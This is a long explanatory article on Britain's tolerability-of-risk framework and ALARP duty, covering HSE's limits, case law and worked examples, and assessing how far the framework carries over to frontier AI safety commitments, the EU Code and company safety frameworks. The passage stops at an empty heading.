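# Objections to using tolerability-of-risk reasoning for catastrophic AI risk

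## What is the tolerability of risk framework, and how does ALARP fit into it?

British safety regulators use the tolerability of risk framework to decide how much danger an industry may impose on its workers and neighbours, and how far a company must go to reduce it. The framework has three regions, for unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks. Anyone who creates a tolerable risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, devised the framework for nuclear power stations in the 1980s and later extended it to all hazards arising from work.

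Policy writers have since applied parts of the framework to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They worry about catastrophic AI risk, the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The objections to applying the framework this way mostly concern its British details, such as what its limits measure, where HSE got them and how much ALARP requires.

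### Origins

Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. In his 1986 report he complained that the public had too little information to understand how the state regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power stations.

The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). HSE recalled that many experts had thought risk figures too difficult for ordinary people, or had feared that discussing them would only provoke objections. HSE wrote for the general reader anyway, invited comments, and left Parliament and the public to make the final judgment about nuclear power's benefits and risks. A second inquiry, under Michael Barnes QC, examined the text closely while considering a new station at Hinkley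 Point. HSE issued a revised version in 1992.

By then regulators were already using the approach for other major industrial hazards. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to all risks under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which places safety duties on employers. HSE had circulated a draft in 1999 and received more than 150 responses. It reported that respondents accepted the framework as universally applicable and named no area where the criteria would cause difficulty. HSE wrote that the framework fits any hazard in principle, but it proposed numerical limits only for a few categories of risk, chiefly the risk of death.

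### Tolerable, acceptable and unacceptable

In 1988 HSE distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable", which are near synonyms in ordinary speech. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is. Tolerating a risk means living with it to get some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, while continuing to watch it and reduce it where possible. A risk can therefore stop being tolerable without growing, for instance if the benefit disappears or the controls lapse. In 2001 HSE added that "tolerable" refers to the willingness of society as a whole to live with a risk, so some of the people who bear a tolerable risk may never have agreed to it.

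HSE draws the framework as a triangle in which risk increases from bottom to top. The top part is the unacceptable region. An activity there cannot go ahead, whatever its benefits, unless the dutyholder (the person or company that controls the activity and is legally required to reduce its risk) can change it enough to bring the risk down. HSE also allows such an activity for "exceptional reasons", such as when emergency crews briefly take risks this high to save lives.

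The middle of the triangle is the tolerable region, where a dutyholder may operate on three conditions. It must assess the risk properly, using the best scientific evidence or, where evidence is lacking, the best scientific advice. It must reduce the remaining risk until that risk is ALARP. It must also review the risk periodically, because new knowledge or techniques may make further reductions practicable.

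Risks in the broadly acceptable region, at the bottom, are about as small as those that people ignore in daily life. Under HSE's nuclear text, the regulator need not ask for further improvement once it is satisfied that the risk will stay this low. Under the 2001 text, regulators would not usually press for more, but the legal duty to take any reasonably practicable measure still applies, however low the risk.

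### ALARP and gross disproportion

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is the duty to keep reducing a risk until the sacrifice needed to reduce it further, in money, time or trouble, would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test comes from a Court of Appeal judgment of 1949. The British statute uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) instead. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, treats the two terms as interchangeable, though some writers do not.

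ALARP differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the dutyholder must adopt the measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure may be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. HSE gives two deliberately easy examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

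The greater the risk, the further the cost of reducing it may exceed the benefit. Just below the unacceptable region, HSE expects considerable effort even for a marginal reduction, while near the bottom of the tolerable region it may not be worth spending anything. Analysts sometimes express this as a disproportion factor, a number by which they multiply the safety benefit before comparing it with the cost. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear sites in Britain, has no formula for setting the factor. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) starts from evidence given to the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks.

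Most dutyholders never do this arithmetic. Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with "good practice", the standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law for that kind of hazard. HSE reserves explicit weighing of risk against sacrifice for complex cases and for new technologies that have no relevant good practice. It tells its staff to expect that even risks that are ALARP will sometimes cause real harm, and calls this "an uncomfortable thought for many people".

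### Whose risk the limits measure

The numerical limits apply to individual risk, the yearly chance that an activity kills one specified person, usually the most exposed. That person is normally hypothetical. For a nuclear site, ONR might imagine someone who lives on the boundary and whose habits expose them to the most radiation. HSE prefers hypothetical people partly because a company could otherwise keep each worker's calculated risk low by replacing staff so often that nobody stayed near the hazard for long.

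To calculate a person's individual risk, analysts estimate how often each important failure will happen and how much gas or radioactive material would escape. They work out how likely the weather is to carry it to the person, whether the person would be indoors, and how the dose would affect them. They then add up the results for all the failures. This is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the estimated likelihoods of component failures and event sequences into the likelihood of an accident.

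Societal risk is the chance and scale of events that harm many people at once. HSE has always treated it separately, because a disaster that kills many people causes disruption and a loss of public trust that the same number of scattered deaths would not.

### Where the limits came from

HSE based its limits largely on risks that people already ran. It found that substantial groups of workers in British industry ordinarily accepted a chance of death of at most about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly the risk for offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofers. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced higher risks. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made the level hard to estimate precisely, but it adopted 1 in 1,000 a year as the line between a risk that is just tolerable for a large group over much of a working life and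 one that is unacceptable.

The limit for members of the public is ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000 a year from any single large industrial plant. HSE gave little argument for the factor of ten. It thought the public's risk should clearly be at least that much lower than workers'. It then observed that the resulting figure "as it happens" matched the average chance of dying in a traffic accident, which supports the limit but was not the basis for it.

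A third number came from the Hinkley Point inquiry, where Barnes proposed a maximum risk of 1 in 100,000 a year to any member of the public from the new station. HSE declined to impose this limit on every plant in the country, but adopted it as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because it judged that modern designs could broadly achieve it. This benchmark falls within the tolerable region and is based on what good engineering can now achieve. An older station that misses it may still be lawful.

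The boundary of the broadly acceptable region is 1 in a million a year, for both workers and the public. HSE compared this with the chance of dying from an electric shock at home, and suggested that readers imagine picking one particular grain out of a pound of sugar. In 2001 HSE also compared it with the background risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra risk of 1 in a million raises that by one part in ten thousand.

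This way of setting limits is appealing because nobody has to say in the abstract what a life is worth or how much danger is too much. But it depends on a long record of deaths from comparable activities, and it assumes that the risks some people take for wages or convenience are a fair guide to the risks that may be imposed on others. HSE recognised the second difficulty, warning in the nuclear document that two hazards with the same chance of death may not mean the same thing to the people who face them. In 2001 it described the limits as guidelines to be used with common sense.

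The upper limits also matter less in practice than their prominence suggests, because they "rarely bite", as HSE put it. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and shore-based fishing, both far below 1 in 1,000. HSE explained that it had derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and that the public often finds a hazard unacceptable when the individual risk is still well below the limit. In most British workplaces, therefore, the main constraints on risk are ALARP and good practice.

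### Three kinds of criterion

In 2001 HSE described the framework as combining three approaches that regulators elsewhere had used on their own. An equity-based criterion starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection, and usually leads to a fixed limit on risk. Under a utility-based criterion, the regulator compares the cost of a safety measure with the monetary value of its benefit, and may deliberately weight the comparison towards safety. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

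HSE thought each of these three approaches inadequate alone. Fixed limits may lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Always requiring the best technology would mean furniture manufacturers had to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. A purely utility-based rule sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify exposing anyone to any risk.

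In the combined scheme, equity-based criteria govern the unacceptable region, and utility-based criteria predominate in the two regions below it. A company therefore weighs costs only after it has met the limit. Technology-based criteria supplement the others in all three regions, largely through the expectation that dutyholders follow good practice.

In objecting to pure utility, HSE also held that society may reject a risk either because harm is too likely or because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood", for anyone to be exposed to the hazard. The limits on individual risk reflect the first reason. The second, which bears on catastrophes, applies at any frequency, so no frequency limit could express it.

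### A chemical plant, worked through

Suppose a company stores liquefied chlorine at a plant with 20 staff and 300 people living nearby. Every figure that follows is invented, except the regulator's limits.

The company's analysts find two accidents that could kill the person in the nearest house. A transfer hose might burst, about once in 500 years, with a 1 in 10 chance that the gas reaches and kills that person. The storage tank might rupture, about once in 50,000 years, with a 1 in 2 chance of the same result. The individual risk is the sum of the two:

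(1/500 × 1/10) + (1/50,000 × 1/2) = 0.00021 a year, or about 1 in 4,800.

This exceeds 1 in 10,000, so the plant is in the unacceptable region, and neither its profits nor the jobs it provides can justify running it in its present form. The company replaces the hoses with fixed pipes and automatic shut-off valves, which cuts the frequency of a burst to once in 10,000 years. The neighbour's risk falls to 0.00002 a year, or 1 in 50,000. Each member of staff runs a risk of about 1 in 20,000, well below the limit for workers, so the plant is now in the tolerable region.

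The company must now show that the risk is ALARP. It looks first to good practice, which may not be enough. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a guide to sites with major hazards, notes that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. The company therefore turns to explicit weighing, which requires the expected number of deaths among everyone exposed. If the 300 neighbours face an average annual risk of 1 in 100,000, the total for neighbours and staff is 0.004 deaths a year, or one every 250 years.

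One option is a sealed building around the tank, with equipment to absorb escaping gas. It would cost £300,000 and halve every risk for the plant's remaining 25 years, preventing 0.05 expected deaths. To compare the cost with the benefit, the company needs a value of preventing a fatality, the sum that official appraisals assign to a risk reduction that prevents one expected death. At £2 million, the benefit is worth £100,000, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the building. With a disproportion factor of 5, however, the benefit counts as £500,000, and the company must build it.

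It then considers moving the tank into an underground vault for £3 million, which would halve the remaining risk. The benefit is £50,000, or £250,000 after weighting by 5, so the company may decline. Any factor between 3 and 60 would give the same pair of answers, because the building costs 3 times its benefit and the vault 60 times.

The neighbour's final risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, still ten times the broadly acceptable level, so the company must keep looking for improvements. HSE would treat a proposal for new houses on the same spot more strictly than the existing ones, because refusing permission for unbuilt houses is cheap compared with altering a working plant. It advises planning authorities against most housing where the individual risk is above 1 in 100,000 a year, and the risk at the nearest house was 1 in 50,000 before the sealed building went up.

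The company in the example needed failure rates for hoses and tanks, which in a real case would come largely from records of past failures. Its calculation gives the same result whether the deaths happen one at a time or all at once, though HSE has a separate criterion for single accidents that kill 50 people or more.

### Present status

HSE still refers its inspectors to the 2001 document. On a web page updated on 30 June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001, with minor changes in 2003. It was also moving the framework onto web pages, with "no intent to change the principles".

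Pressure for change has since come from the nuclear sector. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a review the government had commissioned to speed up new reactors, argued that ministers should define a national standard for tolerability instead of leaving it to individual regulators, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK government accepted that nuclear regulation had become overly cautious. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website promised an independent expert panel on how regulators and industry interpret the framework in the nuclear sector. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the panel was due to report by June 2026, and the government also intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

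Progress has been slow. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations by the end of September, with some clarifications of risk definitions more than 90 days late. ONR is revising the principles its inspectors use to assess nuclear safety cases and expects to publish the final version in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear*, 2026). The government expects to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). Of these changes, the statutory definition could affect ALARP the most, because regulators have until now judged gross disproportion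 case by case.

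## Which parts of the framework have been carried over to frontier AI?

AI companies and governments have adopted the vocabulary of tolerability much more than its working parts. Four things can move from British safety regulation to frontier AI, and each can move without the others:

- the vocabulary, chiefly the idea that some risks are "intolerable" or "unacceptable"
- the three-region structure, with a middle region between an upper and a lower limit
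- numerical limits on how likely a given harm may be
- the ALARP duty, under which a company must keep reducing a risk that is already below the upper limit

An objection to one part of the framework may not apply to the others. For example, if nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, a numerical limit is hard to apply, but a regulator could still require AI companies to follow good practice, which is how most British firms meet the ALARP duty.

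### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose those thresholds, and check whether its models have crossed them. It may develop and deploy a model further only if the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

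The threshold is an upper limit much like HSE's, but it is the only limit. Companies promise to find additional mitigations "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds", so a company just under its threshold has kept its promise. A British dutyholder just under HSE's upper limit, by contrast, would face ALARP's strictest requirements. The commitments apply a test of disproportion only to disclosure, allowing a company to withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also give no numbers for the thresholds, which a company may define by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

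The commitments resemble the British tolerability framework, but nothing in them shows that they derive from it. It is plausible that the word "intolerable" came from British safety doctrine, since the British government co-hosted the summit. But neither the commitments nor the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), mentions HSE, ALARP or the tolerability framework, and HSE's own name for its top region is "unacceptable". The word is also ordinary English, and the drafters could equally have taken it from international standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses it when summarising how one such standard, IEC 31010, explains ALARP.

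The meaning of "intolerable" has also changed. HSE calls a risk unacceptable because of its level, so a hazard can leave the unacceptable region if the harm is made less likely. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, define intolerable risks mainly by the kind of harm. Their list includes discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons of mass destruction and loss of human oversight. They advise developers to map the likelihood of each outcome against its severity, but they don't specify which combinations should count as intolerable.

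### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU completed in July 2025. According to Ziosi and colleagues, signatories apply acceptance criteria to each risk and include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that a model becomes more capable after the assessment, that evaluators failed to draw out its full abilities, and that users find ways around the safeguards.

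The Code sets no common numerical limit. A company may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid of probability and impact, or a range of percentages and of damage in euros. Two companies could therefore comply using criteria that nobody can compare.

The second draft, of December 2024, came closer to the British structure. In the passage Raman and colleagues quote, a company would state the conditions for halting work on a model. These included being unable to keep the risk "below an unacceptable level" and being unable to appropriately mitigate a risk already below that level. A duty to reduce risks that are under the limit is the core of ALARP, although "appropriately" does not specify how much reduction is enough.

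The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a different standard of effort. It says that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a company can conclusively rule out systemic risk by less advanced means. In HSE's terms, this is a technology-based criterion. Unlike the exception under ALARP, which depends on cost, this one depends on the absence of risk.

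Some lawyers would have preferred ALARP. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) concerns the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category from frontier models. The European Commission had proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible", and the European Parliament "as far as technically feasible". The article recommends ALARP as a "third way", arguing that a vaguely defined state of the art would otherwise determine, without any guiding principle, how much risk society bears. ALARP at least requires someone to argue openly about a precaution's costs and benefits. That argument applies equally to the Code.

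### What the companies have adopted

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on capability thresholds, which are stated model abilities that trigger safeguards or a halt. The companies use these thresholds in place of a direct measure of risk, and some of them resemble HSE's regions. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, which covers company policies up to October 2024, explains that OpenAI's original framework sorted models into low, medium, high and critical risk. OpenAI would deploy a model only if safeguards had reduced its risk to medium, and would continue developing it only if they had reduced the risk to high. These two limits govern different activities, and neither creates a middle region in which OpenAI could deploy a model while remaining under a duty to look for further precautions.

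*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of these documents. The researchers all worked at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management. They examined the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit; six other signatories had published nothing. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups from 0 to 100%, and another scored governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency.

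The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. On risk analysis and evaluation it would score only 39%, its lowest score in any of the four groups of criteria, which shows that the whole industry is weak in this area.

That group includes the criterion closest to a tolerability limit, which is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues want this in writing because a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implicit in the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot examine it. A written figure also makes it visible if the company later relaxes its standards. Meta had the highest score, 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

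The main reason for the low scores is that companies described the harm they wanted to avoid but not how likely it might be. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI's figures for misuse were more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion. Neither company said what probability of such an event it would accept. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. It also wrote of its thresholds on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". HSE's limits, by contrast, put a number on the likelihood of a fixed harm, the death of one person.

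None of the 12 companies described a process for setting its tolerance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reported a similar finding about thresholds. Google DeepMind attributed its thresholds to "ongoing analysis" without giving details, and OpenAI had not explained how it defined its own.

These scores measure what companies publish, so a company with strict internal practices and a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed. More fundamentally, the criteria are based on the assumption that nuclear and aviation practice suits AI. Someone who thinks it is a poor fit would not be troubled by a company's low score for not adopting it.

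The benchmark also leaves out much of the British framework. According to its summary, a company should set a maximum risk, choose safeguards that keep the risk below it, and pause if they cannot. Like the Seoul commitments, this sequence does not oblige a company to reduce risk further once it is below the maximum. A company could therefore score well on risk tolerance without accepting anything like ALARP.

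Ziosi and colleagues help explain why acceptance criteria have proved so difficult. A capability threshold indicates that harm is possible, but it often omits outside conditions that determine how likely the harm is, such as who might attack and with what resources. This makes it hard to judge whether a given safeguard is strong enough. Companies also use the thresholds differently: Meta treats them as points at which to stop work, while Anthropic and OpenAI apply stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. Many frameworks lack the safety margin that the EU Code requires. It is also unclear how to combine judgments about separate risks, such as biological weapons and fraud, into a judgment about the whole model, or whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

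Ziosi and colleagues classify one open problem, the uneven use of criteria across companies, as a failure of implementation, which common standards could fix. They classify another, tying criteria to actual harms, as a misalignment with, or challenge to, established risk management. If they are right, companies could not solve the second problem just by copying other industries.

They also point out that many developers now assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as the models already available. The nearest precedent they find comes from European transport regulation rather than the British doctrine. It is a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

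### The case for borrowing more

Behrens and Özcan, of the International Center for Future Generations, argue that governments should set limits before a disaster happens. The United States, for example, introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Advanced AI could cause harm that is hard to predict, irreversible, very large and international. They therefore compare it with four industries that can also injure the public and already have developed systems of control: nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation.

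They find that in all four, public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must prove they meet that standard, while AI companies set their own standards. Numerical limits are common. American nuclear operators must keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and American aviation rules aim to keep critical system failures below one per billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numerical limits and more on judging each site under ALARP.

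This comparison is good evidence for outside regulators, standard tests and repeated inspections. It is weaker evidence for the tolerability framework, because most of the systems compared don't use that framework. Behrens and Özcan say that no other sector shares all of AI's key features, and that the acceptable level of risk is a judgment about trade-offs that no calculation can settle.

People from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed the comparison with AI developers at a meeting during the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's website, some participants doubted that anyone could set precise probabilities for systems that are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This reply somewhat weakens the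 idea that limits must wait for a mature industry. It offers less support for the British limits, which HSE published in 1988, more than 30 years after the country's first nuclear power station opened, and derived from the records of other occupations.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in 2024, as Raman and colleagues report, that developers should define thresholds primarily in terms of risk, meaning likelihood and impact. Such a threshold might state that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage.

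They consider such risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds directly specify how much risk is too much. They also accept that risk thresholds are harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and make decisions mainly by the capability thresholds. An error in estimating risk could still put a capability threshold in the wrong place, but companies would not have to calculate the probability of a catastrophe each time they wanted to release a model.

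In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to AI researchers adopting only parts of the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. AI researchers often justify using safety cases by citing their record in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is relevant only if AI researchers also adopt the methods behind it. In their view, AI researchers have mostly kept the name and tested finished models for dangerous behaviour. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only one step in showing that they are safe.

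The authors also want to carry over the handling of residual risk, the risk that remains after every precaution. Their example is a model that has learned facts relevant to chemical or biological weapons. Developers cannot remove all such material from the training data, so they train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, they add another technique to reduce the remaining failures. At each stage they record what they did and what risk is left, and someone responsible for the risk decides whether to accept it or spend more to reduce it. This process requires no numerical limit, which fits the authors' expectation that many quantitative methods will be hard to apply to frontier AI.

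The hardest case is a model with even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Risk assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues write that the severity in this case would appear to be infinite, so no precaution could be enough. They say that ALARP eases this difficulty, because the person responsible may deploy the system once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They do not work through a case to show this, and they do not mention at this point the upper limit that a risk must meet in HSE's scheme before anyone may weigh costs.

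Supporters of the transfer also differ in how they describe ALARP. Behrens and Özcan read it as "As Low As Reasonably Possible", meaning the lowest level of risk that is economically and technically feasible, though they add that an operator may refuse disproportionately costly measures. They emphasize how much a company must do, while Feakins and colleagues use ALARP to explain when a company may stop reducing risk.

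## What does ALARP actually require?

British law gives some support to both of these descriptions of ALARP. The duty has a stopping point, but no court has fixed where it lies, and lawyers, economists and engineers disagree about how to find it. Some use a cost-benefit calculation. Others deny that numbers are needed, or that ALARP is the duty Parliament enacted. An objection to using ALARP for AI may therefore succeed against only some of these readings.

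### The test in the courts

In the leading case, a Mr Edwards died in a coal mine when an unsupported section of a travelling road, an underground passage used by miners, gave way. According to the book chapter *So Far as is Reasonably Practicable*, only about half the road had proper supports. The National Coal Board argued that shoring up every road in every mine in the country would cost too much for the risk involved, but the relevant cost was that of making safe the road where Edwards died.

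According to the advice charity CASCAIDr, the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained that the phrase requires the owner to make "a computation", weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. To escape liability, the owner must show "a gross disproportion between them", the risk being "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

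Readers have interpreted this passage differently because "computation" suggests arithmetic, while "insignificant" suggests a gap too obvious to need it. Asquith did not include the value of the coal in the comparison, and he named no level of risk at which the owner could stop reducing the risk without making one.

The House of Lords returned to the phrase in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), a case under the 1974 Act. Lord Jauncey called the likelihood of a risk "an important element in the equation", to be weighed against the means of eliminating it, including their cost. An employer must therefore consider probability, even if it never puts a number on it.

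The European Commission later challenged the British wording in court. A 1989 EU directive obliges employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to work, and the Commission argued that Britain had weakened this duty by adding "so far as is reasonably practicable". In June 2007, the European Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (Case C-127/05). It held that the directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault, so the Commission had not proved its case.

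HSE announced in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) that the court had upheld a key element of British law. The victory was narrower than that suggests because, as McDonald explained in *Being reasonable*, the Commission had failed to argue its case clearly enough or with enough evidence. The court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, also wanted the claim dismissed but was less comfortable with the British wording, and McDonald thought the dispute might continue. A critic writing for ETUI-REHS, a trade-union research institute, called Britain's main arguments "red herrings". The critic described a case in which a court concluded that an employer had done everything reasonably practicable solely because workers had ignored their instructions, without asking why they had.

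The strongest judicial challenge to "gross disproportion" came in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who had lost hearing before 1990. Lord Mance called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", in a passage that the law firm Burges Salmon quotes in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. In his view, the employer only had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. The claim arose under the Factories Act 1961 rather than the 1974 Act, and lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts.

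The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) used that disagreement to argue for a new test. It found the case law inconsistent and called Britain an outlier because other countries do not use gross disproportion. It recommended legislation requiring companies to do what is "proportionate", considering the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the number of people it might harm and how badly, the cost and difficulty of a safety measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

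The UK government's plan to define "grossly disproportionate" would keep the concept. The government promised to consult by summer 2026 and to finalise any changes before the end of the year, while maintaining the existing level of protection. Keeping the concept matters to anyone borrowing ALARP because, without the word "gross", ALARP could come close to an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

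### Is ALARP a form of cost-benefit analysis?

If a measure's benefit is worth B and the disproportion factor is D, a cost above B but below D × B means the measure fails an ordinary cost-benefit test but is still required under the gross disproportion test.

Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) set out to resolve this "apparent" conflict in *ALARP*. They attribute the stricter rule to the way "some regulatory agencies interpret ALARP", which leaves open whether the principle itself requires it. In *ALARP and CBA all in the same game*, Ale, Hartford and Slater (2015) observe that ALARP and cost-benefit analysis seem to lie at opposite extremes of decision-making, with ALARP at the qualitative, holistic end.

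Suppose a railway could install equipment that automatically stops trains at red signals. Over its lifetime, the system would cost £31 million and prevent an expected five deaths. The Treasury values a life at about £1.8 million, judging by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's description of £300,000 as one sixth of that value. Rounded up to £2 million per death prevented, that makes the benefit £10 million.

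| Disproportion factor | Most the railway must spend | Verdict on the £31 million system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 million | It may decline |
| 3 | £30 million | It may decline, narrowly |
| 10 | £100 million | It must install the system |

The evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry covers most of this range. Its factor of 10 was for members of the public at high risk, and HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis also cite factors of 2 for the public at low risk and up to 3 for workers. Passengers are members of the public, so whether the railway must install the system depends on how dangerous the line already is. At a factor of 3, the case is close enough to the threshold that raising the value of a prevented death from £2 million to £2.1 million would oblige the railway to install it.

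The ratio of 3.1 in this example comes from a real decision. In 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London, and the resulting crash killed 31 people. In *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* (2019), the safety engineer Keith Miller recounts that the rail industry had rejected a system called Automatic Train Protection, partly because an analysis put its cost at 3.1 times its benefit. Lord Cullen's inquiry found the analysis sound. Miller objects that the inquiry apparently never asked whether 3.1 to 1 counts as gross disproportion.

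Miller adds that the deaths at Ladbroke Grove alone would have justified spending £76 million, at the £2.45 million per life used at the time. This is weaker evidence, because one disaster soon after a forecast does not prove the forecast wrong, and Miller admits the timing could be chance. It matters more that a factor of 10 would have reversed the decision with the rest of the analysis unchanged.

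#### Why the factor might exceed 1

One way to reconcile ALARP with cost-benefit analysis is to treat the factor as a correction for benefits that the standard value leaves out. In 1992 the transport department valued a prevented road death at £660,000. HSE took this as a minimum for other hazards, because research suggested that people would pay more to avoid risks that are involuntary, unfamiliar or especially dreaded. On this view, an analyst who included these extra benefits would need a smaller factor or none, and would count some of them twice by also multiplying by 10.

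Uncertainty provides another justification. Suppose analysts' middle estimate is that a plant will have one major accident every 100,000 years, but they see a 1 in 20 chance that accidents are at least ten times as frequent. If their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten), the average frequency is about 2.7 times the middle estimate. If they instead see a 1 in 20 chance that accidents are at least 100 times as frequent, the average is about 50 times the middle estimate.

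A cost-benefit analysis should use the average estimate of the risk, which is higher than the middle estimate because the high possibilities add more expected deaths than the low ones remove. A company that uses its middle estimate will therefore undervalue safety, and a disproportion factor partly corrects this. But on this reasoning the factor would depend on how uncertain the estimate is, whereas HSE makes it depend on how high the risk is. A dangerous but well-understood job would need little correction, while a poorly understood hazard might need a factor far above 10.

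The factor can also be defended without relying on the economic argument. In *Edwards* the mine owner, who controlled the danger, had to prove that a precaution was unreasonable. Requiring the cost to exceed the benefit by a wide margin before the owner may refuse a precaution fits that burden of proof, because the owner benefits from wrongly refusing one.

#### What regulators let the calculation do

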